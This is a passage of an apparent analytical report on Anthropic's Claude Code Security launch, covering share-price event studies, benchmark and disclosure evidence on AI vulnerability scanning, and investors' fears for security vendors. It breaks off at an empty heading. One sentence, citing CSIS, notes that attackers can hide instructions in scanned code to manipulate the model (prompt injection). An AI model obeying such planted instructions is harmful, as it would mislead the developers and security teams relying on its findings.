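Gong's April paper is about old software systems. Of the 31 companies in its sample, eight, including IBM, earn money from maintaining or modernising old systems. Another 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that rely on such systems. The remaining seven, which serve as the benchmark, are large software and infrastructure companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce. None of the 31 is a cybersecurity specialist. Gong looked at three dates in early 2026, each connected with an Anthropic publication or event.

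| Date | Event | Eight service companies | 16 financial companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Anthropic webinar on using Claude Code in service delivery | −2.22% | −0.97% |
| 24 February | Press coverage of the COBOL news | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| 5 March | Anthropic report on AI and jobs | −0.04% | −3.06% |

The figures are average CARs from the day before each event to the day after. The largest is for 24 February, but the service companies' average for that event shrinks to −0.92% if the window starts on the 24th itself. Nearly all of the effect therefore came on Monday 23 February, the day of the COBOL news, the Citrini report and the higher tariffs. IBM's fall alone lowers a raw average of eight companies by about 1.6 percentage points.

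Gong also found that the service companies did 2.6 points worse than others after accounting for their use of old technology, but the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (t = −1.95). The evidence may be weaker still, because the test treats the companies as independent even though all of them were reacting to the same few headlines. Gong calls the exercise exploratory, and it is best read as a sign that investors distinguished between business models on a day when many shares fell.

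Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used a far larger sample. They built a weekly index of growth in AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models. They then measured how closely each US share had followed this index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the general market, and called this measure AI beta. Each week they sorted the shares by AI beta into five groups of about 680 and compared the highest group with the lowest.

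Their event study covers 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers. From the day of a release by one of the five leading companies to five trading days later, shares with a high AI beta returned on average 1.73 percentage points more than shares with a low one. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.93 points, which was only weakly significant. For the other developers' releases, the gap was 0.98 points before adjustment and 0.25 after, and the adjusted figure was indistinguishable from zero.

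CrowdStrike and other US security companies should be in this sample, but the event study has no separate result for them. Its calendar also omits Claude Code Security, a product built on an existing model, but includes Google's Gemini update of 19 February. The five days after that update contain both the launch and Monday's fall, so the study counts some of the reaction to Anthropic's tool as a reaction to Gemini.

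The study is mainly useful here for showing how much the result of a single event can vary. Borri and colleagues report a t-statistic of 3.31 for the 1.73-point average. With 29 releases, this implies that results for individual releases typically differed from the average by about 2.8 points. If they followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the releases would have had the opposite effect from the average one. Unrelated news pushes results up in some weeks and down in others, and much of it cancels out over 29 events but not in a single one.

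Looking at more companies adds little evidence, because ten security shares that fall together on one afternoon are closer to one observation than to ten. The same investors are selling them for the same reasons. A single event can still show that a group of shares moved unusually at a particular time. For Friday, that is enough to conclude with fair confidence that the launch caused the fall, because the selling began right after the announcement, hit security companies much harder than other software companies, and had no good alternative explanation.

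Daily prices cannot show how much Claude Code Security, the COBOL news and the Citrini report each contributed to CrowdStrike's loss on Monday. All three supported the fear that AI companies would take business from established software companies, and each probably made the others more convincing. Separating their effects would require similar launches on days with less other news, and a few of Anthropic's later security announcements meet that condition.

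## What AI code scanning has been shown to do

On launch day, investors had little to judge Claude Code Security by except Anthropic's description of how it works and the company's claim that its model had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Later, better evidence shows that AI models find many flaws that rule-based scanners miss, but some models raise far more false positives than others, and people fix the flaws much more slowly than the models find them.

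### How the tool works

Take again the website where any customer can read another customer's invoice. In simplified form, two functions in its code might look like this:

```
def show_address(user, address_id):
    address = database.get_address(address_id)
    if address.owner != user:
        return "Not allowed"
    return address

def show_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    return database.get_invoice(invoice_id)
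```

The first function refuses to show an address to anyone but its owner. The second shows an invoice to whoever asks for it.

A rule-based scanner would probably miss the flaw in `show_invoice`, because the mistake is a missing line. A rule that every function fetching a record must check the owner could catch it, but would also flag pages that everyone is allowed to see, such as product descriptions.

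Claude Code Security does not start from a list of patterns. Going by the description that Anthropic published at the launch, it would handle this example roughly as follows:

1. Claude reads the code and works out how its parts fit together. Both functions hand a customer's private data to a visitor.
2. It traces the data. The invoice number goes from the web address to the database, and the invoice comes back to the visitor, without any comparison between visitor and owner.
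3. It re-examines the finding and tries to disprove it. If another part of the program already checks ownership before calling `show_invoice`, the finding is a false positive and Claude should drop it.
4. It rates the severity of the flaw and its own confidence that the flaw is real. Source code alone often doesn't settle the question.
5. It suggests a patch, in this case probably the same two lines that protect addresses.
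6. A developer reviews the finding and the patch in a dashboard. The tool changes no code until the developer approves.

The third step determines how much of a developer's time the tool wastes, but Claude is reviewing its own work and may misread the code the same way twice. CSIS also pointed out that a model can process only a limited amount of code at once, and that attackers can try to manipulate it through the code it reads, such as by hiding instructions in it (prompt injection).

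### What Anthropic counted

The figure of 500 comes from an experiment that Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described on 5 February 2026, when the company released its model Claude Opus 4.6. They put the model in a simulated computer with the latest versions of open-source projects and standard tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, which feed a program random input until something breaks. They gave the model no special instructions on how to use the tools.

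The team looked mainly for memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. These flaws are comparatively easy to confirm because the program usually crashes or a checking tool reports the error. Claude removed duplicates and ranked the remaining crashes. A member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher then validated each flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

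Humans had checked the 500 flaws and Anthropic considered them serious, so the figure is stronger evidence than a count of raw warnings. Some of the searches were also beyond any rule-based scanner. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, fuzzing and ordinary code reading both failed. Claude then searched the change history, found an old security fix, and located another place in the code that still needed the same fix.

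But the experiment is weak evidence that Claude Code Security can catch flaws in business logic and access control, its main selling point. A missing ownership check, for example, doesn't crash a program. Claude could also run the programs in the experiment to check for suspected flaws, while the launch announcement described a product that reads code.

Anthropic also slightly overstated the result in its announcement. Carlini and colleagues had written that some of the flaws had gone undetected for decades. Two weeks later, Anthropic said that all 500 had, and CSIS repeated the claim.

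### How many flaws people have fixed

Few of the 500 could be traced publicly at first. In April 2026 the security company VulnCheck searched the CVE list, the standard public register of vulnerabilities, and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers or their outside partners. Of these, 28 were in the Firefox browser. Anthropic had separately reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity.

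That leaves 12 entries for everything else. The search missed some fixes, because maintainers can repair a flaw without registering it. For instance, the three flaws that Carlini and colleagues used as examples already had patches in February, but none is among the 40.

Anthropic now publishes running totals, which combine the findings of Opus 4.6 with those of its other models. They include Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it announced in April. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for open-source software on 2 November:

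| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from about 6% on 22 May, when Openwall (2026) quoted 1,596 reported and 97 patched.

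The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic sends the most serious-looking findings for review first, so this rate can't be applied to all 37,966. Some confirmed findings also aren't useful, because the rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer doesn't plan to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Of the reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without any review by an outside firm.

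Maintainers also tend to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck compared the ratings for flaws that both had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, while its detailed ledger listed only 202.

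The low number of patches made the security expert Bruce Schneier suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), had offered a more ordinary explanation: many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and volunteers were so overloaded that several had asked Anthropic to slow down. The rise in the patched share since May fits this explanation, but the share is still low, at 12% after six months.

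### Tests against static analysis

Outside researchers have tested Claude models and the general-purpose Claude Code more than Claude Code Security itself. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. The researchers tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex with GPT-5.4, and four established static analysis tools on 265 known vulnerabilities in real programs. They then ran the same tools on 24 current open-source projects, or parts of projects, and estimated how many of the warnings were false.

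| Tool | Known flaws found, C/C++ | Known flaws found, Java | False warnings in current projects, C/C++ | False warnings in current projects, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59% | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| Codex | 60% | 64% | 9% | 32% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 14% | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 7% | 100% | 93% |
| SpotBugs | – | 15% | – | 86% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0% | – | 86% | – |

Claude Code found 192 of the 265 known flaws, about five times as many as CodeQL, the best of the static analysis tools on the full set, which found 37. The known flaws came from existing collections, so the AI models may have seen some of the answers in training, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

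The tools also differed widely in how many warnings they raised. In the current projects, Claude Code raised 131, of which about 28 were real, and Codex raised 44, of which about 35 were real. CodeQL raised nearly 6,900, most of them in a single project whose programming style happened to match one of its rules. A developer can read 131 warnings in a few days, even if most are wrong, but won't read 6,900.

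Codex's excellent score should be treated with some caution, because Li and colleagues used Codex to decide which warnings were real. They checked 621 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 94% of them, but a model may tend to accept its own reasoning.

A further experiment helps explain why the static analysis tools did so badly. Many projects have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, which general rules don't recognise. When the researchers supplied a list of these functions, CodeQL's detection of memory leaks rose from 6% to 56%. Claude Code improved less, from 80% to 96%, so it had already worked out most of the list by itself. It did worse in long files, and one of the leaks it missed was in a file of more than 17,000 lines.

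The comparison leaves out commercial scanners from companies such as Checkmarx and Veracode. It also covers only eight types of flaw, including memory errors and command injection but not missing permission checks.

Snyk, an application security specialist, ran its own test. As a competitor it had an interest in the outcome, and the design favoured its product. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) took ten small JavaScript projects and used as the answer key the 44 flaws that Snyk's scanner had reported, so the scanner scored 100% by definition, as they acknowledged. They ran five Claude configurations five times each on every project. The most thorough one found 81% of the flaws on the list, but 41% of its reports were not on the list. A more careful one, based on Opus 4.6, found 68%, and 8.5% of its reports were not on the list.

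The models were less consistent than Snyk's scanner, which gave the same list of flaws every time. When a model found a flaw on Snyk's list, it usually found it in all five runs, but half of the 161 additional findings appeared in only one run. A company that used a model to scan the same code twice could therefore get noticeably different lists.

Two of the additional findings show why neither Claude's list of flaws nor Snyk's can be assumed correct. In one project, all 25 Claude runs reported that a visitor could tamper with a database command. They were wrong, because the function only printed the command and never sent it to a database. Running the scan again would not have exposed the mistake. In another project, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues accepted that it was probably real.

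Costs are hard to compare because the tests used very different programs. On Snyk's small projects, a Claude scan cost between 6 and 36 cents. The most expensive configuration, with the newer Opus 4.7, matched Snyk's list less closely than the cheapest. Li and colleagues recorded costs of up to $1,248 for one project and running times of up to 77 hours, but these extremes came from specialised research tools built on older models. Snyk's scanner used static analysis, which needs no AI model, and took 15 seconds per project.

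A company cannot assume that every AI model will scan code as well as the leading ones. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested scanning agents built on freely available models such as Qwen 2.5. The agents never found more than a quarter of the flaws, and their false-positive rates ran from 49% to 90%.

AI can also review the alerts that static analysis tools produce. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) reports that at least one static analysis tool wrongly flagged 98.3% of the 1,325 harmless pieces of code in a benchmark. After AI agents reviewed the alerts, the false-positive rate fell to 6.3%. This supports the idea behind the re-examination step in Claude Code Security, though the AI was correcting another program's mistakes, which is probably easier than noticing its own. Tal and colleagues also recommended using AI and static analysis together.

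### Project Glasswing

These tests used models that anyone could buy. Claude Mythos Preview was considerably stronger, and in April Anthropic decided against a general release because the model could also help attackers. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. According to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and two of the companies whose shares had fallen in February, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

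Mozilla's work on Firefox gives the most direct comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the model behind the original Claude Code Security. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic considered serious. Outsiders can't check most of these, because the partners keep a flaw secret until they have a patch.

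The research group Epoch AI found that the monthly number of publicly recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities rose to more than 3.5 times its previous peak after Mythos Preview was announced. The increase doesn't show how much access to the model contributed, because other companies were improving their AI tools at the same time.

### The Mosk study

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tried to isolate that contribution in a paper from November 2026. He compared the 13 Glasswing firms, including IBM, with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models, so the Chinese firms could not have joined at any point. Mosk then compared the change in each group's disclosures between October 2025 and September 2026. The central equation is:

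log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in a firm's products in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft disclosing more than a small router maker, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect every firm. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the additional change at the firms with access. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, those firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month.

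Two checks support the result. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before the partners got the model, and repeating the analysis with a made-up launch date one year earlier showed no effect. The increase included serious flaws, with high-impact vulnerabilities rising by about 150%.

One of Mosk's categories, which is directly relevant to the invoice example, covers flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing authorisation checks and broken authentication. This category also roughly doubled. That is better evidence than the original 500 that AI helps to find such flaws, although it comes from a stronger model used by some of the world's best-equipped security teams.

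The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Against 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was only about 40% and statistically less certain. Some of these firms may have gained access in June, so Mosk ended that comparison in May, after two months and before the largest increases. But the Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules, which may explain part of the 120% increase.

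Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, which explains only a third of the overall increase, or two fifths with a more generous count. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled. Many of these outsiders may have been using public AI models and preferred to search the products of large American companies. If so, part of the measured effect is unrelated to Glasswing.

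#### Fixes and attacks

More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. Mosk measured how long vendors took to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes on outside researchers' findings. The Glasswing firms did not slow down relative to other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. However, the figures include only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed, and according to Anthropic, thousands were still waiting for a patch.

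Mosk found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change.

More disclosures can lower the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit without reducing the number they exploit. The 13 firms used to disclose about 380 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited around 6.5 of these, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclose twice as many and attackers still exploit around 6.5, the share halves.

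So attackers do not seem to have used the additional flaws, which is reassuring, since they also learn from every disclosure. The study does not show that Glasswing prevented attacks. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established, because with only 13 Glasswing firms the estimates may be less precise than they look. Exploitation is also rare, and in the main comparison period attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities within three months. The count for the Glasswing firms is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

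#### Outside researchers

Many large companies pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers who had each found at least one vulnerability in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products than researchers without that background. They reported about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese companies, and they were just as likely to remain active. They seem to have moved to code where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview.

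The percentages represent small numbers of flaws. For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing products, the decline amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years. Their reports on those products had already been falling gradually during 2025, so the launch may not explain the whole decline. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms rose overall, so newcomers more than made up for it.

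Mosk's data end with the vendor's patch and do not show whether customers installed it. The study compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that had weaker AI tools, so it cannot show what AI scanning achieves compared with none. It also does not cover Claude Code Security, the product Anthropic launched in February. CRN reported that the product still did not use Mythos when it became Claude Security.

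### The tool since February

Claude Security has been in public beta for Enterprise customers since 30 April 2026, initially running on Opus 4.7. In *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), Anthropic promised access "soon" for Team and Max customers and named no separate price for the tool. An organisation that already pays for Claude Enterprise can select a code repository and start a scan without additional software.

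The basic procedure is the same as in February, but each finding now comes with an explanation of its likely impact and how to reproduce it. Customers can schedule regular scans, limit a scan to one part of the code, and send the results to the programs they already use to assign work. They can also dismiss a finding and record the reason, so the next reviewer doesn't have to investigate the same false positive.

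Anthropic reported that customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of the beta. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from all of Anthropic's reports. Companies can assign staff to fix their own code, while volunteer maintainers have to find the time. Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many findings customers rejected, so the figure shows that customers use the tool but does not measure its accuracy.

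Anthropic also supplies the same model, Opus 4.7, to security companies. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Wiz were among those building it into their own products by the time the beta opened.

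## Why investors saw a threat to security vendors

On launch day investors had none of these later test results, and most of the companies whose shares they sold do not compete with a code scanner. They worried that Anthropic could go on to replace the specialised scanners, include its own in a subscription that customers already had, and take money from security budgets. They also worried that it could expand into runtime security, where CrowdStrike and others work.

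### Replacing the code scanners

Vendors of static analysis and software composition analysis (SCA) had the most to lose. Forrester wrote that companies with six-figure contracts for rule-based scanning would not ignore an AI platform that reasoned about code as well or better. *Anthropic won't kill cyber, but it will kill some companies*, a Venture in Security newsletter article that otherwise defends the industry, makes the fullest case for the threat. It argues that whoever generates code can also take over testing and securing it. A developer using Claude Code could get the warning and the fix in the program that wrote the faulty line, without the security team having to chase anyone. Scanner companies compete on detection, ranking flaws and clear reports, all of which become harder to charge for once the coding assistant repairs its own mistakes. Some scanner companies publicly welcomed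 the launch, but the article doubts that anyone inside them thought it was good for business.

The vendors can answer that they sell more than detection. According to Forrester, static analysis and SCA products had already shifted from finding every flaw to deciding which ones a company must fix and proposing changes that won't break the program. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, calls finding the flaw "arguably the easiest part now". Most organisations also won't let an AI make large changes to old code unsupervised. Forrester therefore expected scanning to continue, but increasingly as a feature of larger development platforms, which is still bad for companies that sell only scanners.

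Analysts disagreed about whether JFrog belonged in this group. Forrester called its fall the clearest signal of the day, because AI agents now threatened the specialised supply chain controls that JFrog sells. Morgan Stanley's Sanjit Singh thought the fall excessive. Zakomoldina writes in *Just a panic?* that JFrog protects binaries, the finished programs that customers run, while Anthropic's tool reads source code. JFrog drew the same distinction in *From Prompt to Production*.

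JFrog's accounts support Singh's view. On launch day the company lost market value equal to roughly 40 times its 2025 revenue from core security products. Even if Anthropic had taken all of those sales, the loss would be hard to justify. Investors must have expected the security products to grow very fast, or feared for JFrog's main business as well. In June 2026 JFrog released a plug-in for Claude Code in collaboration with Anthropic, which suggests that both companies saw a use for JFrog's platform alongside AI coding agents.

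### Good enough and already paid for

Forrester's main argument was that Anthropic's scanner could take business from security vendors even if it wasn't the best. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for a code scanner and also has a Claude subscription that includes a slightly worse one. At the next renewal, the finance chief will ask whether the difference in quality is worth $200,000. Forrester expected finance chiefs to make this comparison before security chiefs did, and boards to push for it.

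Its precedents come from the large cloud and software companies:

- Amazon's cloud division introduced GuardDuty, which looks for threats in its customers' cloud accounts.
- Microsoft added Defender for Endpoint, a competitor to CrowdStrike's main product, to its licences for large companies. It also launched Sentinel, which collects and analyses security records.
- Google bought Mandiant, which investigates attacks, and later Wiz.

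According to Forrester, cloud companies had built security features to replace other vendors' products. They added the features to customers' existing contracts, so specialist security vendors had to defend their prices at every renewal. Forrester thought AI companies were trying to do in months what had taken the cloud companies years.

Forrester thought that distrust of AI-written code was holding back Claude Code, and that Anthropic released the scanner to reduce that distrust, not to dominate application security. If anything, this motive makes the threat to specialists worse, because Anthropic can profit from extra Claude subscriptions without ever charging for the scanner, while a specialist depends on what its scanner earns.

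The precedents can also support the opposite conclusion. CrowdStrike competes with Microsoft's bundled product and is still one of the largest security companies. Many people once expected the cloud companies to "solve security", according to Venture in Security, but the cloud made new systems so easy to set up that customers needed new kinds of protection, such as tools that check cloud settings. Venture in Security also argues that large organisations pay for reliability, help with audits and a partner they can call when something breaks. If only price and features mattered, most of them would already use free open-source tools.

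Wiz can be used as evidence for either side. Forrester counts its purchase as a case of a platform absorbing security, while CTech points out that Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz even though it had an internal AI tool for finding and fixing vulnerable code. Wiz had grown large despite the cloud companies' own security products, and then became part of one of those companies. But CrowdStrike and Wiz both succeeded, and a fair test of bundling would also count the vendors that lost their customers to a bundle. Neither side offers that count. Forrester's forecast was milder than its headline about a "SaaS-pocalypse". It predicted that the security market would not shrink, but that larger companies would buy many of the specialists.

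### Budgets and prices

A vendor can keep all its customers and still earn less if it has to lower its prices. If a company keeps $20 of every $100 in sales as operating profit and its costs stay the same, a 5% price cut reduces that profit to $15, a quarter less. Benzinga expressed this worry after the sell-off when it asked whether cybersecurity margins were next.

Trackinsight expected total security spending to keep growing and thought the key question was who would receive it. Much of the money has gone to finding vulnerabilities and managing repairs. If AI platforms do part of that work, established vendors may have less pricing power even in a growing market. Gannatti and Kuramshina (2026) wrote in *Disrupted or Discounted?* that investors also feared security products would become harder to tell apart. The two work for WisdomTree, which sells a cybersecurity fund, and considered the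 fear overdone.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman Sachs just ran some ugly numbers on the SaaSPocalypse*, reports that in spring 2026 some technology chiefs were renegotiating contracts, asking to pay based on results, and threatening to replace tools that lacked AI features. The article covers business software in general. Security buyers may be more cautious, because a cheap product that misses an attack can cost far more than it saves.

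Morningstar's *Anthropic’s Claude code security release is not bad news for cyber stocks* gives the best reason to expect vendors to benefit. If Claude can find 500 flaws in open-source programs, an attacker's model can find them too, so defenders will have to spend more. Morningstar expected most of the new money to go to vendors that combine models such as Claude with their own data on live attacks. But those vendors have to pay for the models, so some of the extra spending would go to Anthropic and its competitors, and the vendors' profits could grow more slowly than their sales.

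### From code to alerts

CrowdStrike's main product does not scan code, so a shareholder who sold because of Claude Code Security was guessing at Anthropic's next step. In large companies, teams in a security operations centre triage the alerts from runtime products, deciding which ones are real attacks. Forrester predicted that the AI companies that had just entered code security would eventually automate both triage and detection.

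The attack on the invoice website shows why this is plausible. EDR raises an alert because the web server has started running unfamiliar commands. An analyst then looks up who changed the server recently, checks the administrators' logins, and decides whether to disconnect the server. Much of this work is reading records and drawing conclusions from them, which a language model can also do.

UBS analyst Roger Boyd expected the AI developers to release more security products, but thought they were unlikely to build endpoint agents, network gateways or login platforms, according to Zakomoldina. Morningstar said the developers lack the petabytes of live data that large vendors collect daily and use to train their own models. Joseph Gallo of the investment bank Jefferies thought the AI companies were more interested in partnerships than in displacing vendors. He gave Palo Alto Networks' work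 with Anthropic as an example, according to Dow Jones' *4 Reasons Cybersecurity Stocks Are Primed for a Breakout* (2026).

Boyd's argument is strong for sensors and gateways but weaker for triage. Anthropic doesn't need a sensor on every laptop if a customer can pass CrowdStrike's alerts to Claude. CrowdStrike would still sell the sensor, but might sell fewer of the modules that customers add to it. An investor could therefore agree with Boyd and still expect CrowdStrike to grow more slowly.

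### How a small change in outlook moves a share price

Investors were paying a great deal for that growth. On the eve of the launch, CrowdStrike was worth about $107 billion, or about 20 times its yearly sales, estimated as four times its revenue for the quarter to January. Reports at the time put the multiple at over 21, which is plausible because sales in earlier quarters were lower. If CrowdStrike's sales never grew and all of them were profit, a buyer at that price would need about 20 years to get the money back. JFrog was worth about 11 times its 2025 sales.

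A simple formula shows how sensitive such prices are:

value = cash flow / (r − g)

Cash flow is the money the company will have left over next year, r is the yearly return that investors demand, and g is the rate at which they expect the cash flow to grow forever. The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real company. With a cash flow of $100 million, r at 10% and g at 6%, the company is worth:

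100 / (0.10 − 0.06) = $2,500 million

If investors lower g to 5.2%, it is worth:

100 / (0.10 − 0.052) ≈ $2,083 million

The value falls by about 17%, as much as CrowdStrike's shares did over the two days, because of a cut of less than one percentage point in expected growth. The same cut does less harm to a company that investors expect to grow slowly:

| Expected growth before | Expected growth after | Value before, as a multiple of cash flow | Value after | Fall |
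|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.2% | 25.0 | 20.8 | 17% |
| 4% | 3.2% | 16.7 | 14.7 | 12% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 12.5 | 11.4 | 9% |

Slower growth would barely show in the company's results at first. Cash flow would be less than 1% below the old forecast after one year and less than 4% below after five. In the 6% case, cash flows more than ten years away make up 69% of the value. Good quarterly figures can therefore do little to reassure a shareholder worried about the 2030s. Goldman Sachs likewise attributed the fall in software shares in early 2026 to the industry's long-term prospects, not its current business.

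The formula also helps explain how an analyst could like the industry and still expect its shares to struggle. Gallo of Jefferies thought AI would probably help cybersecurity companies in the end, but wrote that "headwinds will increase before there is clarity" about its effect, according to Tech Newsday's *JFrog shares drop after Anthropic launches Claude Code Security* (2026). Uncertainty can lower a price even when expected growth stays the same. If investors demand a return of 10.8% instead of 10% because the future has become harder to predict, the value in the example falls by the same 17%. Gallo had also called it "naive" to say that AI would not encroach on any part of the industry, and thought investors were waiting for clear data before they regained confidence.

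#### The probability of disruption

Investors may instead have thought in terms of two outcomes. As a second illustration, take a company worth $100 a share if AI leaves its business alone and $50 if AI disrupts it. If p is the probability of disruption, the share should cost:

100 × (1 − p) + 50 × p

At first nobody expects disruption, so p is zero and the price is $100. For the price to fall 17%, to $83, p has to rise by 34 percentage points, to 0.34. If investors had already put the probability at 20%, p would have to rise by about 31 points for the same percentage fall.

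Before the launch, some investors probably put the risk close to zero for companies like CrowdStrike. In mid-February, Goldman Sachs's trading desk offered clients a basket of shares that bet on likely winners from AI and against likely losers. The winners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, according to Oninvest's *Goldman offered stocks to protect against the "soft-apocalypse"*. Goldman reasoned that corporate customers would still want the best protection against online criminals, according to Richardson's *Goldman Sachs names AI winners and losers as tech stocks tumble*. Two days before the launch, Asianet Newsable's *Is CRWD Stock The Safe Haven In AI-Driven Software Selloff?* (2026) discussed CrowdStrike as a possible refuge from the fall in other software shares. Investors who had bought the shares as a refuge lost that reason to hold them when Anthropic launched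 a product with "Security" in its name.

Still, a 34-point rise in the probability of disruption is a very large response to a limited preview of a code scanner. If the launch caused only Friday's fall of about 8%, the part that the evidence ties to it most firmly, a rise of 16 points would be enough, or a cut of about 0.35 points in expected long-term growth. Investors probably reacted with a mixture of lower growth forecasts, more uncertainty and a greater fear of disruption, and share prices alone can't separate them.

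#### Expensive and cheap shares

If high valuations made shares more fragile, the most expensive ones should have fallen the most. Gallo compared each company's enterprise value (its market value plus debt, minus cash) with its expected sales for the next year. By this measure, 63% of the cybersecurity companies he covered were near five-year lows. Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were furthest above their lows, while SentinelOne and Tenable were among the closest.

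Differences in valuation only partly match the two-day falls. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare fell about twice as far as SentinelOne, so valuation may explain part of the gap between CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, its direct competitor. But Palo Alto Networks fell even less than SentinelOne despite its high valuation, and Tenable had one of Monday's largest falls despite its low one.

### Selling the whole sector at once

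When many people sell a fund such as BUG or CIBR, its price drops below the value of the shares it holds. Dealers can then buy the fund, exchange it for those shares and sell them. This lowers the share prices of even companies that have nothing to do with code scanning. The newsletter AI Investing Pulse partly blamed this process for the fall in endpoint, identity and network shares.

Contemporary descriptions of the selling fit this explanation. J.P. Morgan's analysts called the decline "indiscriminate", according to Circlo. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Security Tool as Cybersecurity Stocks Fall* quotes a Bloomberg report in which the trader Dennis Dick described "a mini-flash crash on a headline". But indiscriminate selling need not be fund selling, because a frightened investor can just as easily sell CrowdStrike, Okta and Zscaler one by one.

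The available trading data come mostly from the bank divisions that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades. *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that on 24 February, hedge funds that trade through Goldman Sachs had their largest bets against software and IT services companies, and their smallest bets in favour, since the bank's records began in 2016. This is good evidence that professional investors had turned against software as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the change came after the launch, or whether they traded funds or individual shares.

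Another Goldman note covers the week that ended on 19 February, the day before the launch. According to Hedgeweek, hedge funds were selling shares worldwide at the fastest rate since April 2025, and 42% of their net selling was in macro products, which include funds and contracts on whole markets. This suggests that selling in bulk was common at the time, though the figure covers every industry. J.P. Morgan's hedge fund clients, by contrast, were cautiously buying technology shares again in launch week, including some that looked vulnerable to AI, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds make cautious return to tech after weeks of heavy selling* (2026). Both findings can be correct because each bank sees only its own clients' trades.

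Withdrawals from European cybersecurity funds had been small. Fund selling also cannot easily explain why CrowdStrike fell about five times as much as Palo Alto Networks on launch day, since broad cybersecurity funds hold both. Fund selling may have deepened the losses, particularly on Monday, but the trading data do not show this.

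## Why analysts and specialists called the panic premature

Claude Code Security checks code before release, while most of the companies whose shares fell protect live systems, networks and logins. Nearly everyone who called the selling excessive started from this difference. The difference is a good reason to think the tool would take few of these companies' current sales, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stay out of their markets later.

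### The analysts' objections

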